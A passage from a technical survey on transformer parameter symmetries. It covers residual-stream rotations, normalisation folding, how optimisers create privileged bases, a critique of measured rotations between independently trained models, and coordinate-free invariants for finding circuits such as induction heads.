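Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm. Write $n$ for the division in RMSNorm, and call the learned entries of $\gamma$ its gains:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=n(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma),\qquad n(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\lVert x\rVert^2+\epsilon}} .$$

Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $RR^{\top}=I$. It preserves lengths, because $\lVert xR\rVert^2=xRR^{\top}x^{\top}=\lVert x\rVert^2$. The division therefore commutes with it:

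$$n(xR)=n(x)R .$$

The gains do not commute with $R$, since they stretch each coordinate by a different factor. But in most current designs a weight matrix $W$ multiplies the normalised vector directly, so the gains can be absorbed into that matrix. Replacing $W$ by $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ and setting every gain to 1, which researchers call folding, leaves the function unchanged. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share one normalisation, so its gains are folded into each of them, and the gains of the last normalisation are folded into the unembedding. Folding also removes a smaller symmetry, in which one gain is multiplied by some factor and the corresponding rows of the matrices that follow are divided by it.

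The rotated network then has these weights:

| Part of the network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $E$ | $ER$ |
| Matrices that write to the stream | $W_O,\;W_{\text{out}}$ | $W_OR,\;W_{\text{out}}R$ |
| Output biases | $b_{\text{out}}$ | $b_{\text{out}}R$ |
| Matrices that read from the stream | $W_Q,\;W_K,\;W_V,\;W_{\text{in}}$ | $R^{\top}W_Q,\;R^{\top}W_K,\;R^{\top}W_V,\;R^{\top}W_{\text{in}}$ |
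| Input biases | $b_{\text{in}}$ | $b_{\text{in}}$ |
| Unembedding | $U$ | $R^{\top}U$ |

We can check this by following one token through the network. The embedding supplies $xR$ instead of $x$. A layer computes $n(xR)R^{\top}W=n(x)W$, so its queries, keys, values and neuron activations are unchanged. The layer then adds $yR$ to the stream instead of $y$, which gives $(x+y)R$. The same steps repeat in each layer, and the unembedding cancels the final $R$. Rotary position embeddings don't restrict $R$, because they act on queries and keys after each layer has canceled it.

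Rotating the residual stream by $R$ changes the attention products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ to $R^{\top}W_{QK}R$ and $R^{\top}W_{OV}R$. Comparing these products therefore removes all the freedom inside a head, but not the rotation of the stream.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried such a rotation on a trained language model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The model's normalisation had a single gain for all coordinates, so they didn't need to fold gains into other weights first. They multiplied every matrix by a random rotation or its transpose. The loss rose on average, but by far less than it varies between random seeds. Ashkboos and colleagues use this freedom to compress models by rotating the stream onto its principal components and deleting the least important ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept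 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been tuned for.

### Why the freedom stops at rotations

Elhage and colleagues introduce the idea by saying that the stream could undergo any full-rank linear transformation. That would be true without normalisation, because writing matrices could take any invertible $S$ and reading matrices its inverse. With normalisation, the reading matrices can compensate for $S$ only if some fixed matrix $T$ satisfies $n(xS)=n(x)T$ for every $x$. Leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$, this requires

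$$\frac{xS}{\lVert xS\rVert}=\frac{xT}{\lVert x\rVert}\qquad\text{for every }x .$$

The vectors $xS$ and $xT$ must then point the same way for every $x$, which is possible only if $T=cS$ for some number $c$. Substituting $T=cS$ gives $\lVert xS\rVert=\lVert x\rVert/c$, so $S$ scales all lengths by the same factor and must be an orthogonal matrix times a number.

For example, the vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5. If $S$ doubles the first coordinate, they become $(6,4)$ and $(8,3)$, with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. The normalisation then divides them by different amounts, and no fixed matrix can correct for a factor that depends on the input. If $S$ doubles both coordinates instead, both lengths double and the normalisation cancels the change, apart from a slight error due to $\epsilon$. The scale of the whole stream can therefore also vary.

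*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) ranks a transformer's components by how freely the weights around them can be changed without changing the function the model computes. RMSNorm allows more freedom than activation functions such as GELU, but less than purely linear layers.

LayerNorm needs one more step, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so treats the direction $\mathbf{1}=(1,\dots,1)$ differently from all others. Subtracting the mean is a multiplication by $C=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a row vector, so

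$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=n(xC)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)+\beta .$$

Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the embedding and every writing matrix by $C$. Everything added to the stream then has mean zero, so the stream does too, and the normalisation no longer needs to subtract the mean. The gains fold into the reading matrix $W$ as before, and the offset $\beta$ becomes an extra bias $\beta W$. The normalisation is then just $n$, which commutes with every orthogonal matrix.

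In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) analyzes LayerNorm without converting it and finds a slightly smaller group, the rotations that leave the vector $\mathbf{1}$ fixed. For GPT-2, whose stream has width 768, this group has 293,761 dimensions, while the group of all orthogonal matrices has 294,528. The two results agree because a mean-zero stream lies in a 767-dimensional hyperplane, and the larger group's 767 extra dimensions only change the orientation of that hyperplane.

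Whether the gains can be folded into the weight matrices depends on where the normalisation sits. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition, so the gains also acted on what the stream carried forward to the next addition, and no matrix on that path can absorb them. If the gains differ from one another, the stream's coordinates can be reordered, but little else about them can be changed without changing what the model computes.

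### One rotation for all layers

Each head can have its own internal coordinates, but all layers must share the same coordinates for the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote. If the stream arrives as $xR_0$ and a layer writes $yR_1$, the sum is a rotated copy of $x+y$ for all $x$ and $y$ only when $R_0=R_1$. Van Nierop shows that separate rotations would require an extra matrix on each skip connection, and ordinary transformers have no such matrix.

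This one rotation still leaves a lot of freedom. In GPT-2 it adds 293,761 dimensions to the 1,179,648 that come from the heads. In newer models the rotation contributes more dimensions than the heads do. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, has a stream of width 4,096, whose rotations have $4096\times4095/2=8{,}386{,}560$ dimensions. Its 32 attention layers contribute only 4,227,072 in total, about half as many, because rotary embeddings and grouped queries restrict their symmetries.

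All layers share the rotation $R$, so a searcher who recovers it from one layer knows it for every other layer.

### What happens to a template

Suppose a researcher finds that a previous-token head in model A writes its result along a direction $u$ of the residual stream, and that an induction head in a later layer reads along $u$. The researcher might store the 4,096 numbers in $u$ as a template and search model B for heads that write or read along the same direction. If B is a rotated copy of A, the corresponding heads write and read along $uR$ instead. For a random rotation, the cosine similarity between $u$ and $uR$ averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$. The search would miss the circuit, although B contains it exactly. Any head in B that happened to write or read along a direction near $u$ would be unrelated to the circuit.

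The relation between the heads is the same in both models. If one head writes along $u$ and another reads along $v$, the strength of their connection is $uv^{\top}$, which $R$ preserves because $(uR)(vR)^{\top}=uv^{\top}$. A template therefore has to consist of such relations or express its directions in terms of something both models share, such as the vocabulary.

The two streams can also differ in width. Theus and colleagues point out that a rectangular matrix with orthonormal rows or columns can place a narrow network's stream inside a wider one without changing the function the network computes. A template of width 64 could therefore occupy any 64-dimensional subspace of a host's 4,096-dimensional stream.

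### Why separate training runs should disagree

That rotated copies exist does not mean that training produces them. The usual argument that it does starts from the random initial weights $\theta_0$ and a single training step $T$. It assumes that the initial weights favour no direction of the stream, so that $R\cdot\theta_0$ is exactly as likely as $\theta_0$. It also assumes that training from rotated weights gives the rotated result:

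$$T(R\cdot\theta)=R\cdot T(\theta).$$

If both hold, every rotated copy of a finished network is as likely as the network itself, so two training runs end at independent random positions on their orbits. If the two networks also compute the same things in the same way, the rotation between them is uniformly random (it follows the Haar distribution). This argument does not show that they do. The two runs might instead end on different orbits, in which case no rotation relates them.

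The initial weights favour no direction if the designer draws their entries independently from a normal distribution. Drawing the entries uniformly from an interval favours some directions over others, because the resulting vectors fill a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. Adding a fixed table of position encodings to the stream also breaks the symmetry, because every model that uses the table starts with the same directions for position.

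For the training step, consider plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a writing matrix $W$ with gradient $G$. Rotating the network leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient at $WR$ is $GR$, and

$$WR-\eta\,GR=(W-\eta G)R .$$

Momentum and ordinary weight decay also preserve the rotational symmetry, because both only add multiples of past gradients or of the weights. Learning a separate gain for each coordinate breaks the symmetry, and so does Adam, the optimiser behind most language models. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so its first step keeps only the sign of each entry. For a gradient of $(3,1)$, Adam's first step has the direction $(1,1)$. If the coordinates are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(1.4,2.8)$ and Adam again moves along $(1,1)$, but this is $(1.4,0)$ in the original coordinates. The direction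 of Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates used to write the weights.

Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, and flipping a coordinate's sign only flips the sign of its update. Reordering the coordinates or changing their signs therefore turns one possible training run into another equally likely one. So even if Adam makes individual axes meaningful, there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of one model to correspond to coordinate 17 of another.

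### Where privileged axes come from

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out. Tim Dettmers found evidence of one in the residual stream of large transformers, where certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Without a privileged basis, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates instead of concentrating in one.

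Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one token in a test batch of about 131,000. As a more general measure, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are extreme. When features point in random directions, the stream's coordinates look normally distributed, so a kurtosis above 3 is a sign of a privileged basis. The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

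Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single gain and does not subtract the mean. The extreme values remained and, if anything, grew. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which acts on each coordinate separately, but the trained model worked equally well after they rotated its weights.

Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers all computed in one set of coordinates and passed information through another. The extreme values appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed, and the stream itself had a kurtosis near 3. In the other model, every read and every write had its own rotation, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models reached the same loss as an ordinary one, so a transformer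 does not need privileged axes to learn. Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on coordinates, and they provisionally attributed the extreme values to it.

Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout the gradient descent run, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Because the two runs used the same architecture and data, this is much stronger evidence than a process of elimination, but it comes from one small model.

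Some newer optimisers, such as Muon, use updates that rotate with the gradient. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix's gradient, $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and in its ideal form uses $UV^{\top}$ as the step. Rotating the gradient to $U\Sigma V^{\top}R$ therefore rotates the step to $UV^{\top}R$. But Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) note in *ARO* that developers often still use Adam-style updates for the embeddings and unembeddings when they train the other matrices with such methods. Both matrices connect directly to the residual stream, so a model trained with Muon may still have privileged axes.

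If Adam singled out every axis equally, the unknown rotation would be one of the $2^d\,d!$ ways of reordering $d$ coordinates and choosing their signs. The measurements do not establish this, because a few dozen extreme coordinates can raise the kurtosis regardless of the other 1,200. Most of the rotation may therefore remain undetermined.

### Measuring the rotation between trained models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) claims to have measured the rotation between independently trained transformers and found it uniformly random. One set of networks consisted of toy models, each with 104,448 parameters, two layers and a stream of width 64. McCann trained them on sequences of three kinds of brackets to report, at each position, the bracket type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid. The other set consisted of nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a six-layer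 language model with a stream of width 512, each trained from a different random seed.

McCann trained sparse autoencoders on each network's residual stream, the same tool that Gorton used on InceptionV1. The encoder determines how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder holds the features' directions. Together they form a dictionary. McCann then applied one network's dictionary to another network's activations and scored the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect, 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative if it is worse than that.

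Next came a correction. Let the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the centred activations of two networks on the same text. Finding the orthogonal matrix that brings them closest is a Procrustes problem:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert A_2R-A_1\rVert,\qquad A_2^{\top}A_1=U\Sigma V^{\top}\;\Rightarrow\;R=UV^{\top}.$$

McCann then rotated the second network's activations by this $R$ and applied the first network's dictionary again. The table also gives the distance $\lVert R-I\rVert$ between the fitted rotation and the identity matrix, measured over all the entries.

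| Networks | Explained variance before the fit | After the fit | Distance from identity | Expected for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared embedding and output weights | below 0 at every internal position | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Toy, fully independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |

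McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted Pythia rotations with those of random ones and found no detectable difference. Within a single Pythia run, between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the distance was only 16.81. McCann calls this a single data point, but it fits the expectation that two networks with a common history share part of their coordinates.

The match between 31.99 and 32.00 is less impressive than it looks. For an orthogonal matrix,

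$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

so the distance depends only on the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. A matrix that moves every coordinate one place along has trace 0 and a distance of exactly 32. Its eigenvalues are also spread evenly around the unit circle, so it would pass the eigenvalue comparison too. McCann did rule out plain reorderings separately. The nearest one lay at a distance of 29.6, about as near as one finds for a random matrix.

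By the same formula, a distance of 10.80 between toy networks of width 64 implies a trace of 5.7. That is much larger than a random rotation would typically give, since its trace has a standard deviation of about 1 at any width. The fully independent toy networks therefore do not all differ by uniformly random rotations, although McCann describes their distances as matching the prediction to within 5%. The toy uses a fixed position encoding, which may give all its versions some directions in common.

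A deeper problem is that the fit returns a full rotation even when the data determine only part of one. If the activations span only $k$ of the 512 dimensions, any orthogonal matrix on the remaining $512-k$ fits equally well, and the one returned depends on numerical noise. With $k=100$, the data would leave 84,666 of the rotation's 130,816 degrees of freedom undetermined. McCann describes the activations that enter Pythia's first layer as extremely low-rank, which means that much of the rotation fitted there must be arbitrary. Yet the rotations from that position pass the eigenvalue comparison as well as all the others do. The comparison evidently cannot distinguish rotations that reflect a random relation between two networks from rotations that the fitting procedure filled in arbitrarily.

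### Dictionaries that match too well

McCann's own dictionary measurements conflict with a random rotation. If two Pythia models had learned the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, their decoder directions would be unrelated. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best match for any given direction would then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4096}{512}}\approx0.18 .$$

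The encoder reads from the same stream that the decoder reconstructs, so rotating the stream rotates both. This conflicts with McCann's explanation for the reported average best matches of 0.91 to 0.93, which is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

The dictionaries may instead resemble each other because of how McCann trained them. The Pythia activations came from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 in all, only 16 for each of the 4,096 features. If all the dictionaries started from the same random values, so little training might have left their decoders close to those values. This is a guess, since McCann does not discuss the starting values, but it would explain high similarity between models whose streams have nothing in common.

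The recovery after the fit is also weaker evidence than it appears. In the toy setting, McCann fed the dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the rotated activations of another network. A rotation can score this well by lining up the overall spread of the two sets of activations, without matching any individual feature.

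A more demanding test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models rose from 0.01–0.07 before the fit to 0.25–0.44 after it. The models clearly share some structure that a rotation reveals. But even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with McCann's conclusion that rotation explains most of the difference. A shared rotation of activations would also be weaker than a parameter symmetry, and McCann could not make the toy networks' weights match.

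McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions that an experimenter adds to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Vectors built in one Pythia model disturbed the output of the other Pythia models 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the output of the original model. This fits the view that a direction loses its meaning in another model. According to the abstract, the fitted rotation lets such vectors transfer, but the Pythia experiments used only uncorrected vectors. McCann's post on the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists improvement after the correction among the predictions still to be tested.

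No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments. The nearest evidence comes from Theus and colleagues, who fitted a rotation to the weights of small transformers and found its eigenvalues spread roughly evenly around the unit circle. That result alone has the same weakness as McCann's comparison. However, when they adjusted the rotation so that the average of the two networks performed well, most of its angles changed by less than 45 degrees, which suggests that the original fit found a real correspondence.

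In the post, McCann invites scrutiny of the uniform-rotation claim and offers to give up the rotation account if a fitted rotation fails to improve dictionary transfer between two models of more than 10 billion parameters. This test is easy to pass, because aligning the spread of the activations would improve transfer even between models with different features. A better test would be to align only the principal axes of the two sets of activations and measure how much of the improvement remains.

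## Quantities that do not depend on the choice of coordinates

The simplest response to arbitrary coordinates is to compare only quantities that do not depend on them. An invariant is a function $I$ of the weights that takes the same value everywhere on an orbit:

$$I(g\cdot\theta)=I(\theta)\qquad\text{for every parameter symmetry }g\text{ and every }\theta .$$

If an invariant differs between the template and a part of the host, the two lie on different orbits, and the searcher can rule out that part without trying any alignments. If the invariant is equal, they can still lie on different orbits. For example, a rule that assigns the number 7 to every network is an invariant, but it cannot distinguish any two networks. An invariant is complete if it separates all orbits, so that $I(\theta)=I(\theta')$ only when some symmetry turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$.

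In the XOR network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights and bias by its outgoing weight gives $(1,1,0)$ and $(-2,-2,2)$ for the template. The reordered and rescaled host gives the same two vectors in the opposite order, so the unordered pair is an invariant. This invariant is incomplete, because a neuron that computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ also gives $(1,1,0)$, although it is active exactly where the template's neuron is not. Including the sign of each outgoing weight with its vector makes the invariant complete, as long as no outgoing weight is zero.

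### The QK and OV products

Changing the internal coordinates of a transformer's attention head leaves the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ unchanged. When the conditions of the theorem by Tran, Vo and colleagues hold, the unordered list of pairs $(W_{QK},W_{OV})$, one per head, is a complete invariant of an attention layer under changes made inside that layer.

Rotary position embeddings require a longer list, because $W_{QK}$ then gives the attention score only at distance zero. Write $W_Q^{j}$ and $W_K^{j}$ for the two query and two key columns that belong to plane $j$, and $J$ for a quarter turn of that plane. At distance $\tau$ the score comes from

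$$W_QR_{\tau}W_K^{\top}=\sum_j\Big[\cos(\tau\theta_j)\,W_Q^{j}(W_K^{j})^{\top}+\sin(\tau\theta_j)\,W_Q^{j}J(W_K^{j})^{\top}\Big].$$

Turning or stretching a plane leaves both of its products unchanged, and the products from all the planes together determine the head's scores at every distance. A head of width 128 has 64 planes and therefore 128 products. $W_{QK}$ is the sum of only half of these products, so two heads can have the same $W_{QK}$ and still attend to different positions.

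### Circuits written in tokens

A rotation of the residual stream still turns $W_{OV}$ into $R^{\top}W_{OV}R$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended both products to the model's vocabulary, which has no arbitrary coordinates:

$$C_{QK}=E\,W_{QK}\,E^{\top},\qquad C_{OV}=E\,W_{OV}\,U .$$

The rotation now cancels at every junction:

$$(ER)(R^{\top}W_{OV}R)(R^{\top}U)=E\,W_{OV}\,U .$$

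The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ of $C_{QK}$ measures how strongly a token $s$ attends to an earlier token $t$. Elhelo and Geva use the matrix $C_{OV}$ to see which tokens a head promotes.

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, these matrices describe almost everything the heads do and can reveal mistakes that nobody has observed. Suppose a head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". $C_{QK}$ links "in" and "at" to the earlier "keep", and $C_{OV}$ links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". No weight links all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

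With its gains folded into the weights, RMSNorm multiplies each row of $E$ by a positive number. This preserves rankings within a row of $C_{OV}$ but can change rankings within a row of $C_{QK}$, because its columns are rescaled too. Normalising the embeddings before comparing attention scores accounts for this rescaling.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied the same idea to MLPs. A neuron's incoming weights become a list of tokens that activate it, and its outgoing weights become a list of tokens that it promotes. They compared two copies of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds and found that each layer of one copy aligned well with the same layer of the other. They also moved a classifier of film reviews from one model into another, translating between the two streams through the shared vocabulary. In 30% of cases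 the result was 70% accurate without further training. Guessing between positive and negative reviews would give about 50%, so some information does transfer through the vocabulary, though most transfers did not reach 70%.

The translation fails where the stream does not hold token information in a form the embedding or unembedding can read. $C_{OV}$ describes a head that reads raw embeddings and writes straight to the output. But a head in a middle layer reads a stream that many layers have already changed, and later layers process what it writes. Any MLP along the way is nonlinear, so no fixed matrix can represent the whole path. Elhelo and Geva mention that earlier work partly remedies this by passing the embeddings through the first MLP before multiplying.

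They also measured how often the projection gives a readable result. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they gave the language model GPT-4o the tokens that the head affects most and the tokens to which it maps them. GPT-4o described a pattern for 60% to 96% of the heads in middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% of those in early and final layers. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. The figures for middle layers are higher than the argument about intervening layers would suggest. The figures for early layers may be lower because heads there compute features that only later layers use.

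If two models use different tokenisers, the rows and columns of their token-by-token matrices don't match. A searcher can restrict both matrices to words that are single tokens in both models, but this excludes rare words and most names.

### Singular values, eigenvalues and copying

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $C_{OV}$ has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers usually reduce it to a few numbers. The singular values of $W_{OV}$ are one option, since a rotation of the stream leaves them unchanged, but they can be identical for heads that do opposite things. If one head has $W_{OV}=I$ and another has $W_{OV}=-I$, all singular values are 1 in both cases, but the first head adds what it reads to the stream and the second subtracts it. If $EU$ is close to the identity, the first head would promote the token it attends to and the second would suppress it. No rotation $R$ turns one head into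 the other, since $R^{\top}(-I)R=-I$.

Eigenvalues do tell the two apart, because they are all 1 for $I$ and all $-1$ for $-I$. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of $C_{OV}$ to detect copying. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own score. A random matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. One way to turn this into a copying score is

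$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and $-1$ if all are negative. Nobody has to build the huge matrix to compute it, because $C_{OV}$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the small matrix $W_O\,U\,E\,W_V$, of size $64\times64$ for a head of width 64. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this measure, which agreed with their own reading of the entries.

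Eigenvalues are not complete either. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 2 and so a perfect copying score. But in the matrix on the right, the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues warn of such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They also found heads in larger models that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, and the diagonal of $C_{OV}$ may not capture this kind of copying.

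A single matrix has a complete list of such quantities. Wilhelm Specht proved in 1940 that two real matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection of the coordinates exactly when every product of copies of the matrix and its transpose has the same trace for both. The trace of $W$ separates $I$ from $-I$, and the trace of $WW^{\top}$ is 5 for the left-hand matrix above and 30 for the right-hand one. In practice the list is too long to be useful, and a trained network never matches a template exactly.

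### How strongly two heads connect

Circuits depend on what one layer passes to another. Between two neurons, the measure is the dot product of the direction that one writes along and the direction that the other reads along, which no rotation of the stream can change. Between two heads, it is a product of matrices. The earlier head, numbered 1, can affect the later one in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
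\text{through its queries:}&\quad W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{QK}^{(2)},\\
\text{through its keys:}&\quad W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top},\\
\text{through its values:}&\quad W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{OV}^{(2)} .
\end{aligned}$$

The composition score that Elhage and colleagues define is the size of the product relative to its factors. For keys it is

$$\frac{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}(W_{OV}^{(1)})^{\top}\big\rVert}{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\big\rVert\,\big\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\big\rVert},$$

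where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. If the two heads' orientations are unrelated, the mean square of the score is exactly $1/d$, so in GPT-2, with $d=768$, a typical value is about 0.036. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored far below this kind of baseline, which suggests that trained heads tend to stay out of each other's way.

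Elhage and colleagues later reported that a bug had affected their diagram of composition scores. To save time, their code had moved a factor from one end of the matrix product to the other. This preserves traces and eigenvalues but not the norm. The resulting score was not an invariant, since rewriting a head's queries and keys in other coordinates can change it. The corrected diagram kept the main connection between heads and added others that the bug had hidden.

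The score can also rate a narrow but perfectly clean connection as weaker than chance. For example, two heads of width 64 in GPT-2 whose 64 singular values are all equal score $1/\sqrt{64}=0.125$ if they share all 64 directions, the highest possible score for such heads. If they share only one direction, they score $1/64\approx0.016$, less than half the random baseline.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) ran into this kind of problem in *Talking Heads*. Pairs of heads that experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used a singular value decomposition to split each head into components that each read along one direction and write along one direction, and scored the components separately. This made several connections clear. For example, a head that detects repeated tokens passed information to later heads mainly through two of its components.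 In the example with a single shared direction, scoring the right component against the other head raises the score from 0.016 to 0.125. But scoring every component multiplies the number of comparisons by 64, so more high scores will arise by chance.

### An induction head as a template

These quantities are enough to write down an induction head without naming any coordinate. Suppose the text contains A B … A. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B to the first A and writes $e_AW_{OV}^{(1)}$ at B's position, where $e_A$ is the embedding of A. When the second A arrives, a later head compares it with what the stream holds at B. The part of the attention score that comes from the previous-token head is

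$$e_A\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(e_AW_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}=e_A\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}e_A^{\top} .$$

This is a diagonal entry of a matrix over the vocabulary. If the diagonal entries are large, the later head attends to whatever followed the same token before. Its OV circuit then has to copy B to the output. The template consists of four conditions:

| What the circuit needs | Quantity | Condition |
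|---|---|---|
| The earlier head attends to the previous token | Attention score by relative position | Highest one position back |
| The later head's keys read what the earlier head writes | Composition score through keys | Well above that of other pairs |
| The later head looks for the same token | Eigenvalues of $E\,W_{QK}^{(2)}(W_{OV}^{(1)})^{\top}E^{\top}$ | Mostly positive |
| The later head copies what it finds | Eigenvalues of $E\,W_{OV}^{(2)}\,U$ | Mostly positive |

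The attention score by position can also be computed from the weights. If the model adds a table of position vectors $P$ to the stream, this score is $P\,W_{QK}P^{\top}$. With rotary embeddings, it follows from the products for each plane.

Elhage and colleagues tested the two eigenvalue conditions on a two-layer model without MLPs. All the heads they had identified as induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both conditions. This result isn't circular, a concern they raise because they had first noticed these heads by their high composition scores. Those scores are based on norms, which don't capture sign, so a high score is equally compatible with a head that avoids tokens it has seen before. The positive eigenvalues are therefore additional evidence.

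A network can also perform induction in ways that this template does not cover. If position vectors are part of the stream, one head can find the earlier A and copy its position, and a later head can then attend to the next position, without any previous-token head. Other induction heads use several earlier heads to match longer stretches of text. Failing to find the template's patterns would therefore rule out only one kind of induction circuit.

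### Recognising heads from their parameters

MAPS, the recogniser that Elhelo and Geva built on $C_{OV}$, is the best-tested use of these ideas on large models. They applied it to 20 relations in six language models with up to 70 billion parameters. A head gets a word pair right if the target word is among the top 10 entries of the source word's row, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large. For copying, the limits are the top 1 and top 3. They count a head as implementing a relation if it gets at least 15% of the pairs right, a threshold they chose partly by looking at randomly initialised heads. To find heads that suppress a relation, they apply the same test to the negated row. This uses the sign of the entries, which singular values discard. Between 20% and 36% of the heads they classified suppress at least one relation.

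In Llama-3.1 8B, the score correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with the heads' actual outputs for most relations. It did much worse at linking companies to products (0.46) and works to places (0.44). Correlation shows only that a head produces such outputs, so Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads and measured how well the model could still answer. These are some of their results for Pythia 12B:

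| Relation | Accuracy before | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before → without the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that the ranking identifies heads the model needs. It is weaker evidence about any single head, because the experiment removed up to 150 at once. The comparatives also show that the damage can spread to other tasks. In Llama-3.1 the drops were often smaller, but they still exceeded both baselines for 9 of 11 relations.

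MAPS also found all the heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying names or recalling capitals in two smaller GPT-2 models. It flagged 25 further heads in one and 46 in the other. Those heads may work in circuits that nobody has studied, or they may be able to copy names but never do so. The highest scores for a given relation were similar across models from different developers, whose raw weights could not be compared in this way.

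MAPS assumes that the searcher can write the template as pairs of tokens. Elhelo and Geva tested whether it also works for words that a tokeniser splits into pieces. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the score predicted a head's behaviour on such words about as well as on single tokens, or better. But MAPS does not cover positional heads or idioms, and since it ignores $W_{QK}$, it cannot be used to identify an induction head.

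### Networks trained to read weights

Researchers can train a neural network to find useful invariants instead of choosing them by hand. A network that takes another network's weights as input is called a neural functional network. To handle symmetries correctly, it has to be equivariant, meaning that when a symmetry changes the input weights, the values in each layer change in a corresponding way. A last step can then remove the remaining dependence on the choice of coordinates, so that the prediction is an invariant.

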